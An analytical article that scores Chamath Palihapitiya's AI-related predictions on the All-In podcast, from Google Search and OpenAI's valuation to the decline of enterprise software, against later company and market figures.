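# Chamath Palihapitiya's AI predictions in All-In's annual forecast episodes

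## How the annual predictions episode works and how its forecasts can be scored

Chamath Palihapitiya is a Sri Lankan-born venture capitalist and the chief executive of the investment firm Social Capital. Since 2020 he has co-hosted All-In, a weekly podcast about business, technology and politics, with three other investors: Jason Calacanis, who moderates, David Sacks and David Friedberg. Its Apple Podcasts description calls them "industry veterans, degenerate gamblers & besties". Around each New Year they record a predictions episode, in which every host makes forecasts for the coming calendar year (the forecast year) in a fixed set of categories. They review these forecasts in the next year's predictions episode.

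Palihapitiya's AI forecasts in these episodes rest mostly on three arguments. He argues that models trained on the same data with enough computing power end up giving the same answers, so no company keeps a lead for long. He also expects AI to make software so cheap to build that companies charging high prices for it will suffer, especially software-as-a-service (SaaS) companies, which sell subscriptions to online software. Finally, he thinks a handful of technology companies make up too much of the stock market's value.

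Palihapitiya has a financial stake in some of his forecasts. He founded 8090, which uses AI to help build business software, so when he predicts trouble for established vendors, he is also making the case for his own product. His investment firm, Social Capital, was an early investor in Groq, which designs chips for inference (running a trained model to answer requests). Predictions of cheaper and faster inference therefore imply demand for Groq's chips.

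Palihapitiya is open about such interests. Asked for the business winner of 2023, he said he would choose a company from his own portfolio, according to the transcript *E110*. He named Relativity Space, a maker of 3D-printed rockets whose first large funding round he had joined. He said he could not see past the current market forecasts and would rather pick a company. He expected a launch within three weeks that would unlock about $10 billion of orders. The rocket flew in March but failed to reach orbit.

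### The episodes and their categories

The episode with forecasts for 2022 came out on 29 December 2021, according to the podcast's feed (All-In Podcast, 2021). Later episodes came out in January. The 2023 episode appeared in the first week of the month, the 2024 episode on 6 January, the 2025 episode in early January with the investor Gavin Baker as a guest, and the 2026 episode on 10 January.

The 2022 episode had eight rounds: political winner and loser, business winner and loser, most contrarian belief, best-performing asset, most anticipated trend and most anticipated media. A year later the hosts added the biggest business deal and the worst-performing asset, which made ten. These categories strongly influence what kind of claim a host makes. The two asset rounds are the easiest to check, because an asset has a price at the start and end of the year. A pick for most anticipated trend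 can hardly be wrong. For "biggest business loser", the hosts have to name one but there is no set threshold, so a host can mean a falling share price, shrinking sales or just a company whose time he thinks has passed.

The contrarian round takes the most care to score, because a host is meant to say what others don't believe and need not think it likely himself. Friedberg's contrarian belief for 2024 was an increased risk that someone would use a nuclear weapon in war, but he put the chance at only 1 to 2 percent, according to *E160* (2025), a machine-generated list of that episode's forecasts.

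Palihapitiya tends to frame his predictions as trades, whatever the category. For 2023 he merged the political winner and loser into a "spread trade", a bet on one thing combined with a bet against another. He backed Nikki Haley for the Republican presidential nomination and bet against Ron DeSantis. In *E110*, Sacks agreed that someone could place the bet cheaply and that it had good upside, but said he did not think it would happen. Such predictions are hard to score because a bet can be worth making even if it will probably lose. For example, a bet that pays twenty to one is worth making at a ten percent chance of winning, though it loses nine times in ten. Haley never won the nomination, but she stayed in the race longer than DeSantis, so the trade could have made money even though the forecast of a Haley victory failed.

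An investor who talks this way can be wrong most of the time and still do well, so a simple count of hits and misses will underrate him. Scoring him fairly would require the odds he had in mind, which Palihapitiya seldom gives on the show.

### Looking back on air

The hosts review their old picks briefly on air and don't keep score. At the start of a round, Calacanis reads out each host's pick from the year before, often with a single price figure, and then asks for the new ones. In January 2023 he recalled that for 2022's biggest political loser he had chosen Biden, Trump and "the extremes", Palihapitiya had chosen the progressive left, Sacks had chosen Nancy Pelosi, and Friedberg had chosen American influence. He noted that Pelosi had just finished her tenure, but no one mentioned that the Squad, a group of progressives in Congress, had just grown from six members to nine.

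The State of AI Report, a yearly survey of the field, has published 78 predictions since 2018 and graded 69 of them. It gives a reason for every verdict so that readers can dispute the grading, and it has a rule for predictions that are partly right, such as those that get the trend right but the company wrong, or the event right but its size wrong. All-In's review of its past predictions, by contrast, is more a prompt for banter, and listeners who want verdicts mostly have to judge the predictions themselves.

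The hosts took a step towards outside scoring in the 2025 episode. Each could now make one or two "super predictions", and Calacanis said the show would put these on Polymarket, where people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Such a contract needs a deadline and a written rule for what counts, which the ordinary rounds lack. Its price also shows roughly how likely traders think the event is. That helps with the contrarian problem, because a correct forecast should count for more if the market price was ten cents than if it was ninety. But one or two contracts per host would leave most of an episode's claims uncovered.

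### The 2022 forecasts, and what is missing from them

Palihapitiya's business winner for 2022 was small business, which he compared to David competing with today's Goliaths. His business loser was Visa and Mastercard, together with everyone else who depends on card fees of 2 or 3 percent. American Kahani's *End of MasterCard?* and Benzinga's *'Biggest Losers' In 2022 Will Be Visa And MasterCard* reported the second pick. He again had a trade in mind, which was to bet against the card companies and buy well-designed "Web3" projects, meaning payment systems built on the technology behind cryptocurrencies. He said the card companies had reached their peak market value and that the disruption would come quickly.

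The predicted decline did not happen. Visa's revenue rose from about $24.1 billion in 2021 to $29.3 billion in 2022, according to *E61* (2025), a machine-made list like the one for 2024. Between the end of 2021 and the end of 2024, Visa's market value rose from about $469 billion to $617 billion, and Mastercard's from $352 billion to $488 billion.

The small-business forecast is harder to score. *E61* judges it wrong, mainly because of what happened in later years. In 2023 the "Magnificent 7" (Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and Tesla) gained about 71 percent, while the other 493 companies in the S&P 500 index rose about 6 percent. But in 2022 itself the Goliaths did badly, and the Nasdaq index, which is weighted heavily toward large technology companies, fell by a third. Small firms were pessimistic too; a standard survey of their optimism stayed below its long-run average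 from January 2022 until late 2024. Palihapitiya had said the Davids would do well "over the next several decades", starting in 2022, so the forecast can be scored on that year or on the longer period. So far it has not held up on either.

*E61*, a machine summary of the episode, lists more than forty predictions by the four hosts for 2022, on the midterm elections, Covid, crypto, lab-grown meat and a Tolkien series, but none about AI. A second machine summary, Summify's *E61*, has none either. The omission is not surprising, because OpenAI released ChatGPT eleven months after the episode, but it means Palihapitiya's record on AI starts with the forecasts for 2023.

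Palihapitiya made no forecast about AI regulation or dangers from AI systems in the episodes for 2022, 2023 or 2025. His recorded AI forecasts for 2024 were also commercial. They concerned the cost of copying a business and OpenAI's enterprise value, which is what the whole company is worth (for a private company, this is usually inferred from a funding round or a sale of existing shares). The 2024 episode also covered AI and copyright, but those predictions came from other hosts. Calacanis predicted that the New York Times and OpenAI would settle their lawsuit for at least $100 million, and he and Friedberg expected large licensing deals. In the 2026 episode, the hosts argued over whether AI would displace workers or raise demand for them, according to Summify's *All-In's 2026 Predictions* (2026). Palihapitiya's AI forecasts can therefore help us assess his judgment of companies and markets,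 but not how well he foresees policy or accidents.

### A standard for scoring

Three questions seem worth asking of each forecast. Was it specific enough that a supporter and a sceptic would agree on whether it came true? Did it come true within the forecast year? Did the reasoning hold up later, even if the date was wrong?

The third question is included because Palihapitiya usually attaches a date to his argument, and the argument can prove right after the date has passed. It is also the easiest question to abuse, because something resembling a broad trend will turn up given enough years. A late vindication should therefore count in favor of the reasoning, but the original forecast should still count as a miss. His claim that Visa and Mastercard had peaked was specific, failed in 2022 and looks worse now. His pick for best asset of 2022, a basket of lithium, nickel, cobalt and graphite,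 was also specific and also missed, but by less. Lithium rose by 70 to 80 percent and nickel by about 40 percent, while cobalt fell by more than a quarter. Energy shares returned about 66 percent, more than any sensible mix of the four.

### Grading by machine

David Schnurr, a software developer, tried to score the whole podcast automatically. *E61* and *E160* both come from his project, which he presented in December 2025. His system transcribes each episode, identifies speakers by comparing voices, extracts every claim about the future and rewrites it as a clear statement. A language model then searches the web and grades each claim as right, wrong, ambiguous, or inconclusive if too little time has passed. Palihapitiya was the least accurate of the four hosts. Friedberg came first overall and Sacks did best on AI, though Schnurr found that most of the hosts barely beat a coin flip.

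To check for bias, he ran the grading with two models from rival companies, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4.1. They agreed on 89 percent of the right-or-wrong verdicts, and where they differed, Grok more often marked the forecast wrong. This suggests that the choice of model had little effect on the verdicts, but both models could make the same mistake because they used the same web pages and instructions.

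The shared mistakes are easy to find in the lists. The system graded Friedberg's 1 to 2 percent chance of nuclear use wrong because no one used a nuclear weapon, although the estimate is described as reasonable in the explanation under the grade. One host said that if Stripe, the payments company, went public in 2022, it might be the most valuable technology listing ever. Stripe stayed private, and the system graded the forecast wrong instead of void. Friedberg also wondered aloud whether 2022 might bring "some sort of natural catastrophe", and the system graded this right because of the floods in Pakistan. In *E160*, the claim that OpenAI's value would fall appears twice, once as Palihapitiya's forecast and once as a remark by Calacanis about investors losing money, and the system counts both.

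Palihapitiya's grades for 2022 show that a tally of right and wrong forecasts may mean little. The explanations in *E61* attribute ten forecasts to him, of which two were graded right, six wrong and two ambiguous. One correct forecast was that All-In would hold a conference in Miami in May and branch out into other media, which was the hosts' own plan. The other was that peer-to-peer payments would rise out of Africa and destroy the traditional payment networks. The system graded this right because African mobile-money transactions grew by about 22 percent in value that year, to $836.5 billion. Yet it gave him two "wrong" grades for the same idea, that new payment systems would quickly displace Visa and Mastercard.

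The coin flip is a poor benchmark for similar reasons. A coin is right half the time on a yes-or-no question, but the hosts' claims range from near-certainties, such as a television series arriving in its announced year, to long shots, such as Palihapitiya's prediction that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would challenge Chuck Schumer for his Senate seat in June 2022 and lose. Someone who predicts only announced events will score well without telling listeners anything new. Schnurr's ranking is therefore decent evidence that Palihapitiya makes bold claims that often fail, but it doesn't show whether they fail because they are bold or because his judgment is bad. For any single forecast, the explanation under the grade is more useful than the grade itself.

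### Who said what

Scoring a forecast requires knowing who made it, and the show's written record is unreliable for this. The transcript *E110* has no speaker labels, so readers must infer who is talking from the conversation. It is also garbled in places. Where Calacanis recalls the political winners for 2022, *E110* has "Chamath says you should bang", while VoiceRank, another automatic transcript, has "Chamath said Xi Jinping".

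Machine summaries add errors that are harder to spot because the text reads smoothly. TubeGraph's account of the 2024 episode credits Palihapitiya with picking vertical SaaS (subscription software for a single industry) as a business loser and startups that build language models as one of the worst assets. Both picks would suit his arguments, but in the review a year later the hosts attributed them to Friedberg and Calacanis. The hosts' version is more reliable, since those two were in the room and had no reason to claim a colleague's forecasts. The summary in Speak's *2025 Predictions with bestie Gavin Baker* presents Palihapitiya's 2024 forecast about OpenAI as a new one for 2025, probably because Calacanis reads the old picks aloud in the middle of the new episode and the software didn't separate them from the new ones.

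## Models that converge: Google Search in 2023 and OpenAI's value in 2024

Palihapitiya made his first AI forecast on the show in January 2023, about five weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He predicted that Google Search would be the year's biggest business loser, as measured by its profitability and engagement. A year later he predicted that OpenAI's value would fall. He made both predictions because he thought several other companies could build whatever the leading company had built, so its lead was worth less than people supposed.

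### The argument, step by step

In *E110*, Palihapitiya distinguished training from inference and attributed ChatGPT's skill to training on a crawl of the entire web. He said five or six other organisations could crawl the web and pay for the computing, naming Oracle, Microsoft, Google, Facebook and the Chinese internet companies. With enough time and money, he argued, they would "converge on the same training, which will lead to the same inference". People would then find good answers in many places, and Google would no longer seem much better than its competitors.

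This let him predict that Google would lose usage without predicting which services would gain it, which he found harder. Either he or Calacanis (the transcript doesn't mark the change of speaker) then suggested that Google could lose 10 or 15 percent of its usage to all the other services combined. That might not make any one of them important, but it would measurably hurt Google.

Late in the episode, Palihapitiya gave a more general version. With enough computing power, he said, models trained on the same data "will converge to the same answer", so the leading company is "just getting there first". He made exceptions for a company that tuned its model by hand, which he thought brought problems of its own, and for one that trained on data nobody else had.

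The idea that models converge has a mathematical basis. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text. If it gave the correct piece a probability *q*, its penalty is −log *q*, which is small when *q* is close to 1. The average penalty over all the text is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. That optimum depends only on the data, so two models that learned perfectly from the same text would make the same predictions, whoever trained them.

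Real models stop well short of the optimum, and where they stop depends on their size, design, training time and how carefully their developers cleaned the data. A perfect predictor of web text would not be a good assistant, because much of the web is not helpful. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT further on people's ratings of its answers. Palihapitiya treated such hand-tuning as an exception, so his argument did not fully apply even to ChatGPT, the product that inspired it.

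The forecast made an exception for unique data, which one of the hosts, probably Calacanis, illustrated with Apple's watch data, a weather company's records and Google's search data. If Google's search data protects it, Google is an odd choice for the year's biggest loser. A year later, Prof Galloway's *2024 predictions*, by the marketing professor Scott Galloway, started from nearly the same premise and reached the opposite conclusion. He compared language models to refineries and proprietary content to oil, and picked Alphabet, Google's parent company, as his big technology stock because of everything it holds in Search, Gmail and YouTube. Alphabet's shares rose by more than a third in 2024.

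### Google Search, in 2023 and since

The forecast was wrong for 2023 itself. Alphabet's annual report shows that revenue from Search and related products rose about 8 percent, from $162.5 billion in 2022 to $175.0 billion in 2023. Alphabet doesn't publish a separate profit for Search. The closest figure is the operating profit of Google Services, which also includes YouTube and devices. It rose from about $83 billion to $96 billion.

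The pick looked more reasonable in January than it did by December. Search revenue fell about 2 percent from a year earlier in the last quarter of 2022, a rare decline for Google. But ChatGPT had been out for only a month of that quarter, and the whole advertising market was weak. By the last quarter of 2023, Search revenue was growing at about 13 percent a year.

In early 2023, Microsoft roughly tested this argument by putting OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing. The test didn't depend on rival models catching up with ChatGPT, because Bing used a model from the same company. Yet All-In Predictions (2025), the site where Schnurr publishes his machine-graded forecasts, put Bing's worldwide share at only 3 to 4 percent in 2024 and 2025, with Google still near 90 percent. People may not switch search engines even when equally good answers are available elsewhere. Google is the default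 on most phones and browsers, and searching there is a habit. Google also added a chatbot and AI answers of its own.

Palihapitiya had said the loser was easier to identify than the winner, but in the same episode Friedberg chose OpenAI as the business winner of 2023, calling it "way too obvious to be anything else". He expected startups to build their products on its tools. By the end of the year OpenAI's value had roughly tripled, and the pick was described as a huge success in the January 2024 episode, according to Summify's *E160*.

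Usage data over a longer period supports Palihapitiya more. The 90 percent figure compares Google with other search engines, so it doesn't measure how many questions people now take to a chatbot instead. Social Capital's *All-In's Liquidity '26* (2026), his firm's notes from an All-In event, lists 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and a search share for OpenAI of a little over 11 percent. The notes don't define "search share", and OpenAI is a rival that matters. Still, a loss of 11 percent is within the range that he or Calacanis suggested.

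The harm to Google hasn't appeared. Search revenue reached $198 billion in 2024 and exceeded $50 billion in every quarter of 2025. Google's share of searches can fall while its revenue rises. If its share dropped from 100 to 89 percent, it would still handle more searches than before as long as the total grew by over 12.4 percent. Chatbots may have added many new questions instead of taking existing ones. They also seem to have taken many questions that never earned Google much, such as requests for help with an essay, which few advertisers pay to appear beside.

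Palihapitiya named a specific year, and Search revenue has grown every year since. Google's lost usage could still reduce its profits eventually.

### The $29 billion share sale and the copyright argument

As the hosts were finishing the January 2023 episode, news broke that OpenAI was in talks to let existing shareholders sell shares at a valuation of about $29 billion. The reported buyers were the venture firms Founders Fund and Thrive Capital.

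One host said he would buy at $29 billion because OpenAI could become a $300 billion company. This was probably Friedberg, since the speaker went on to repeat his argument about startups building on OpenAI's tools. Another host asked what the price was based on. At about 30 times earnings, close to Google's multiple, $29 billion implied yearly profits of roughly $1 billion. But OpenAI was reportedly losing $3 million a day on computing, or about $1.1 billion a year.

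Palihapitiya objected that OpenAI needed content nobody else could train on. He said he didn't know how OpenAI would manage that, but assumed that such smart investors had asked, which is much more cautious than predicting failure. Anyone who bought at a $29 billion valuation would have had more than ten times their money by 2025, when a funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank valued OpenAI at $300 billion.

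The strongest prediction in the exchange almost certainly came from Calacanis, who said that OpenAI had no rights to its training data and that the owners would sue it into oblivion as soon as it charged for the product. Palihapitiya thought the copyright law was unsettled. He suggested an AI equivalent of robots.txt, the file websites use to tell search engines what they may crawl. He also distinguished AI from search, because a search engine sends people to the page while a model makes a new work from it. When Calacanis proposed that models cite their main sources, Palihapitiya replied that a model spreads what it learns over trillions of internal numbers, so nobody could separate the sources that had shaped an answer from those that hadn't.

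In June 2025, two California judges found that AI companies' training on copyrighted books was fair use, though one said such copying will often be illegal; Anthropic later settled separate claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion (The Rio Times, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, 2026). The combined lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November 2026 (Authors Alliance, *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2026).

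Copyright also matters to the convergence argument, because if every developer had to buy exclusive rights, each would train on different data and the models would be less likely to converge. OpenAI bought licences in 2024 from the Financial Times, Condé Nast, Time and others. Its News Corp deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years, according to *E160*, but that is less than 0.2% of investors' valuation of OpenAI that autumn. If the archives had given OpenAI a decisive advantage, the publishers could surely have charged more.

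### OpenAI's value in 2024

For his contrarian belief of 2024, Palihapitiya said, "I think the enterprise value of OpenAI goes down." He expected the same for similar companies and thought OpenAI would be the most obvious case. TubeGraph and Summify's machine summary give the same main reasons for his prediction, which had more to do with the whole industry than with any fault of OpenAI's.

One reason was speed. According to TubeGraph, he said AI tools took 30 to 50 seconds to answer a request, which made it impossible to build serious software on them. He also called the price of a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) "untenable". He expected competition from new cloud services to fix both problems, with answers in milliseconds and prices of 10 to 20 cents per million tokens. This would help open-source models spread. Companies selling access to private models would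 then have to cut their prices, and profits would move elsewhere in the industry.

The forecast is easy to score because investors valued OpenAI several times. *E110* gives the first figure below, and *E160* gives the rest.

| When | What happened | Value of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Talks over a sale of existing shares | $29 billion |
| Late 2023 | Employee share sale | about $86 billion |
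| February 2024 | Share sale led by Thrive Capital | about $80 billion |
| October 2024 | New funding of $6.6 billion | $157 billion |
| 2025 | Round led by SoftBank | $300 billion |
| Later in 2025 | Sale of existing shares | $500 billion |

The apparent fall of about 7 percent in OpenAI's value early in 2024, which would have supported Palihapitiya's forecast for a few months, is doubtful. Press reports in late 2023 already named Thrive as the leader of the $86 billion sale, so the two figures probably describe one transaction, first as planned and then as completed. By late August, bids for existing shares implied values above $100 billion, some as high as $143 billion. The October round valued OpenAI 83 percent above the late-2023 figure. In November SoftBank agreed to buy $1.5 billion of employees' shares at the October price, so the forecast was clearly wrong at the end of the year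 too.

In the January 2025 review, Calacanis said that OpenAI's value had "roughly doubled", which rounds up a little. He then made a similar bet against the company himself. A year earlier, he had also predicted that people buying at a valuation of about $90 billion would soon have paper losses.

OpenAI raised another $122 billion in March 2026, according to Social Capital. That was more than the company was worth when Palihapitiya made his forecast. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

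### Why cheaper models didn't mean cheaper companies

Palihapitiya's price forecast soon proved right. In July 2024 OpenAI charged developers 15 cents per million input tokens for its small model GPT-4o mini, in the middle of his range, though output cost 60 cents. His forecast about speed also did well. In February 2024 Groq, a chip company he had backed from its start, suddenly became famous for how fast its hardware ran language models. According to TubeGraph, Groq had almost no customers two months earlier and signed up 3,000 within days.

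Prices have kept falling since. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best private ones.

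The early steps of the argument have held up fairly well. Several companies could train such models, and any particular level of ability did become cheap and widely available. The argument went wrong in concluding that the leaders would be worth less. If a company's prices fall 13-fold and its customers use 13 times as much, its revenue stays the same. A model that is both cheaper and better can easily attract more use than that. Many customers also move up to the newest model, where the price has not yet collapsed, instead of buying the same level of ability as it gets cheaper.

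This makes "just getting there first" the weakest part of the argument. The best models keep improving, so a developer who stays a few months ahead gets a new period with little competition each time. The phrase would be fair if models had a fixed endpoint, because every developer would eventually reach it and the head start would soon stop mattering. A company that wants an AI agent to finish a day's programming work has good reason to pay for the model that succeeds more often. Social Capital's notes describe OpenAI moving from prices based on its costs to prices based on what the work is worth to the customer, which a seller of a commodity can't do.

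Staying near the front has also become far more expensive. According to the same notes, a gigawatt of computing capacity costs about $50 billion in total and brings in about $10 billion of revenue a year. In 2023, Palihapitiya assumed that half a dozen organisations could meet his condition of "enough time and money". Some still can, but the cost keeps smaller rivals out, which protects the leaders even though none of them has a secret method.

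### Was he early?

No company has kept its lead in AI models, which supports Palihapitiya's view that they would converge. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the top. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* that he didn't expect AI to be "a winner-take-all market or even close to it". He thought AI would spread into every product like the transistor, which didn't make its inventors the world's most valuable company.

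OpenAI's accounts also support Palihapitiya's case. In April 2026, an All-In discussion summarised by Shortform (2026) contrasted Anthropic's growing operating profits with OpenAI's negative contribution margins, meaning that serving customers cost OpenAI more than they paid. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Its annual revenue rate barely changed between September and November. Some of the industry's profit also went elsewhere, as Palihapitiya had predicted. According to Podcast Digest's *What You Can Learn From Our $20B Deal*, Groq spent seven years without finding a market until language models suited its chips almost by accident, and it then made a $20 billion deal with Nvidia.

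This argument supports his predictions about prices and perhaps about OpenAI, but he expected the value of the leading model companies in general to fall. Anthropic went public in November 2026 and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI would have to lose 83 percent of its 2025 value of $500 billion to return to $86 billion. If that happened now, it would more likely be because Anthropic and Google had beaten it than because models had become a commodity.

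Palihapitiya had softened his position by May 2024. According to All-In Predictions (2025), he still expected the leading models to converge at a very high level, but thought most of the money would go to the "scaffolding" around them, such as infrastructure and tools. He also named OpenAI as one of four companies that would matter in the coming years. This version fits the evidence much better, partly because it allows for model companies building the scaffolding themselves, as OpenAI and Anthropic now do by selling coding agents as well as access to their models.

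## Cheaper software: startups, SaaS and the established vendors

Palihapitiya expected cheap AI to let a few people build in months what used to take a large software company years. They could copy an established product, charge far less for it and still make a profit. He picked the companies he thought would gain from this for 2024, and for 2025 he picked the ones he thought would lose, the large vendors he calls the "software industrial complex".

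### Startups as the winner of 2024

Palihapitiya picked bootstrapped startups (those that grow without outside investors) or profitable ones as his biggest business winner for 2024. AI was plainly his reason. All-In Predictions quotes him as saying that people were underestimating "how cheap it's going to be to copy an existing business", and that companies would face disruption within months instead of decades. According to TubeGraph, he expected models to become 10 to 100 times better, computing 10 to 100 times cheaper and energy 10 times cheaper. New companies could then challenge established ones that spent heavily on staff and processes.

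Two weeks earlier he had said on the show that AI "may be the biggest disruptor to VC in the end" (Fortune, 2023). The two claims are consistent, since a founder who can build a product for very little money needs less venture capital.

The startup pick has no obvious measure. All-In Predictions grades it as wrong, mainly because American venture funding recovered to about $209 billion in 2024 and AI startups took a record share of about 46 percent. This is weak evidence because a startup can raise money without winning. All-In Predictions also cites the rising cost of training the best models, but a startup that copies an invoicing tool pays to use an existing model, and the price of doing that was falling fast.

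The verdict still seems right. The grader's two best examples of bootstrapped success are Surge AI, which had more than $1 billion of revenue in 2024, and Midjourney. Surge sells training data to AI developers and Midjourney generates images, so neither got big by selling a cheap copy of an existing product. The argument also has a gap, because if a small team can copy a product in months, another can copy the copy, and the price keeps falling until nobody makes much. Customers would certainly benefit, but it's less clear that the startups would.

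### The trade against late-stage private companies

Palihapitiya's other 2024 pick was to buy public technology shares and bet against late-stage private technology companies, mostly SaaS. Cheap copies made with AI would hurt such companies, but the trade also made sense without AI. Many of them had last raised money in 2021, when prices were very high, and a private company's official value can stay unchanged until someone buys its shares.

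In the January 2025 review, the hosts cited a 10 percent rise in a technology fund but gave no figure for private companies, which several firms track. Free Writings' *The State of the Private Markets in 2025* (2025) reports figures from Nasdaq Private Market, a venue for trading private shares. Forge's *Q1 2025 Investment Outlook* (2025) includes a competing venue's index, which gives bigger companies more weight, and Cambridge Associates' *US PE VC Benchmark Commentary* (2025) measures the returns of venture capital funds.

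| What it measures | Change in 2024 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq composite (public) | +29% | Free Writings |
| S&P 500 (public) | +24% | Free Writings |
| Private companies, weighted by size | +17% | Forge |
| US venture capital funds | +6.2% | Cambridge Associates |
| Private company shares | +3% | Free Writings |

Private companies rose in value on every measure, but the trade would have worked because public technology shares rose more. Someone long the Nasdaq composite and short private shares would have gained between 12 and 26 percentage points before costs. The hosts' 10 percent figure would not have settled whether the trade worked, because it is higher than two of the private measures and lower than the third.

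The lower private figures are probably the fairer test of a bet against SaaS companies. By the third quarter, Forge's size-weighted index was up 9.4 percent and its equal-weighted index only 2.4 percent, according to Forge's *Q4 2024 Investment Outlook* (2024). The gap was partly due to a few strong performers, such as the weapons maker Anduril. Forge's *A Tale of Two Cities* found that a basket of private AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, gained 51 percent in the second half of the year, while companies outside AI lagged.

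PitchBook's *Q3 2024 US VC Valuations Report* (2024) does show median valuations rising at every stage of venture investment, but those medians cover only companies that raised money, and many weaker ones were delaying fundraising. Results were worse in the public market, where half of the year's listings of private companies worth over $1 billion, excluding healthcare, came at a reduced valuation, according to Stanford and Zheng (2025) in *US VC Backed IPO Expectations*.

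The trade was a good call for 2024, though hard to carry out because there is no easy way to bet against a private company. Keeping a bet against private companies as a group after 2024 would have been a mistake, because AI made a few of them enormously valuable. Morningstar credits Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI with much of the gain in the largest private companies in 2025, and its *Unicorn Market Monitor* (2026) found private companies beating public shares again early in 2026.

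### The case against the "software industrial complex"

By September 2024 Palihapitiya's predictions had extended to the biggest products in business software, the "systems of record" in which companies keep their customer, finance and staff data. According to All-In Predictions, he said that within 5 or 10 years alternatives would cost a fraction of the price and nobody would be able to justify paying for the old products.

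Three months later, in the 2025 episode, Gavin Baker was the first to pick enterprise software as the worst-performing asset of the coming year. Palihapitiya endorsed the choice and supplied much of the argument. He described an enterprise product as a set of business rules wrapped around a database, with a price that also has to cover a large sales operation that adds nothing to the product. He argued that finance chiefs want savings and that a rival will eventually offer for $10 what the vendor sells for $100. The name of his company, 8090, comes from the same idea and stands for 80 percent of the features at a 90 percent discount.

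Salesforce, the largest seller of software for managing customers, spent about 35 percent of its revenue on marketing and sales in its financial year to January 2025, and less than 15 percent on research and development. If AI made programming free, a rival with otherwise identical costs could cut its price by roughly 15 percent. To reach a 90 percent discount, it would also have to do without most of the selling and support and accept much thinner profits. Lower selling costs would have to supply more of the discount than cheaper programming, which is the new part of the argument.

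He has also made a much larger prediction, without giving a date. According to All-In Predictions, he said the world spends about $5 trillion a year on software and related things, and he expected that to shrink to about $500 billion. His starting figure looks high, because it is close to common estimates of all IT spending, including hardware and telecoms.

### What happened in 2025

The prediction did well as a forecast of share prices, although enterprise software wasn't literally the world's worst asset. The hosts treated the pick as a success in their January 2026 review. The S&P 500 rose 17 percent in 2025, while ServiceNow fell 30 percent and Workday 18 percent. Summify also lists falls of 23 percent for DocuSign, 9 percent for Dropbox and 6 percent for Box. These are chosen examples, but software shares as a group also trailed the market. IGV, a fund that tracks North American software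 shares, gained only about 6 percent, even with Microsoft and Palantir in it.

The businesses held up better than the shares. Palihapitiya had said, "I think you're going to start to see fissures in those businesses in 2025", and All-In Predictions judges this broadly right. It cites Salesforce's forecast of only 8 to 9 percent growth, the slowest growth in SAP's cloud business since 2023 (still 22 percent), and Workday's layoffs of 1,750 people, or 8.5 percent of its staff. Adobe grew by 10 or 11 percent and reported record results while its shares fell. ServiceNow, the worst of the hosts' examples, was still growing strongly.

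The word "fissures" is loose enough to include slower growth, but Salesforce's growth had been slowing for years, from 18 percent in its 2023 financial year to 11 and then 9 percent. The slowdown started before anyone could have built a cheap AI copy of its software. The fast-growing competitor in the grader's account is Databricks, which is little like the $10 rival. It is a heavily funded data company, founded in 2013, that expected more than 50 percent growth and $4 billion of revenue. Palihapitiya was right about the shares in the year he named, but there was still little evidence that AI rivals were taking the vendors' customers.

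### The 2026 forecast and the February sell-off

Palihapitiya again chose the software industrial complex as the biggest business loser of 2026, this time emphasizing maintenance and upgrades. He said about 90 percent of the vendors' revenue comes from maintaining software that customers already have or moving them to new versions, and the rest from first sales. According to Video Highlight's machine summary of the episode, AI would make this work cheaper, which would shrink the revenue and let startups compete for it. Customers could then pay less to maintain their old systems, without anyone having to copy the product.

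Software shares fell hard within a month. Podcast Digest put the sector about 25 percent below its autumn 2025 high, a loss of $2 trillion. Spoken Goods' *Epstein Files, Is SaaS Dead?, Moltbook Panic, SpaceX xAI Merger* (2026), dated 7 February, reports that investors were already calling the fall the "Claude crash", after Anthropic's model. INSEAD Knowledge's *Will AI Eat SaaS for Lunch?* blames a widely read Citrini Research essay, which imagined AI destroying the software industry, for wiping out nearly $1 trillion in days. That essay appeared in late February, so it can't have started the decline.

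AI did cause much of this fall, but mostly because investors feared what it would do later. According to the notes in Spoken Goods' *Software Stocks Implode, Claude's Hit List, State of the Union Reactions* (2026), Palihapitiya explained the fall by saying that investors had stopped asking when AI would affect the vendors' cash flows and begun asking whether they would last at all. Investors would therefore pay less for each dollar of profit.

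A small change in that belief can change prices a lot. Suppose a company's cash flow grows 5 percent a year forever and investors want a 10 percent return. They will pay 1/(0.10 − 0.05), or 20 times this year's cash flow. If they then see a 2 percent chance each year that the business disappears, they will pay roughly 1/(0.10 + 0.02 − 0.05), or 14 times. The price drops by 29 percent even if no customers have left. The sell-off therefore helped Palihapitiya's record as a stock picker, but it is weak evidence for his claim that maintenance revenue would shrink.

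In the same February episode, he predicted that companies' operating costs would fall steeply as a share of revenue, but that the part of those costs going to technology would go "way up", according to Stellar Moments' *Software Stocks Implode*. That is hard to reconcile with a market falling from $5 trillion to $500 billion. Both could be true if the money went to AI models and computing instead of software licences. But customers may also use far more software as it gets cheaper, as they did with AI models, in which case total spending needn't shrink.

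### Did 30 engineers do the work of 3,000?

These predictions depend on software becoming cheap to build, and Palihapitiya offered 8090 as proof. He said its 30 engineers did the work of 300 and within a year would do the work of 3,000. He didn't explain how he got these numbers, and 8090 has published little evidence that could confirm or refute them.

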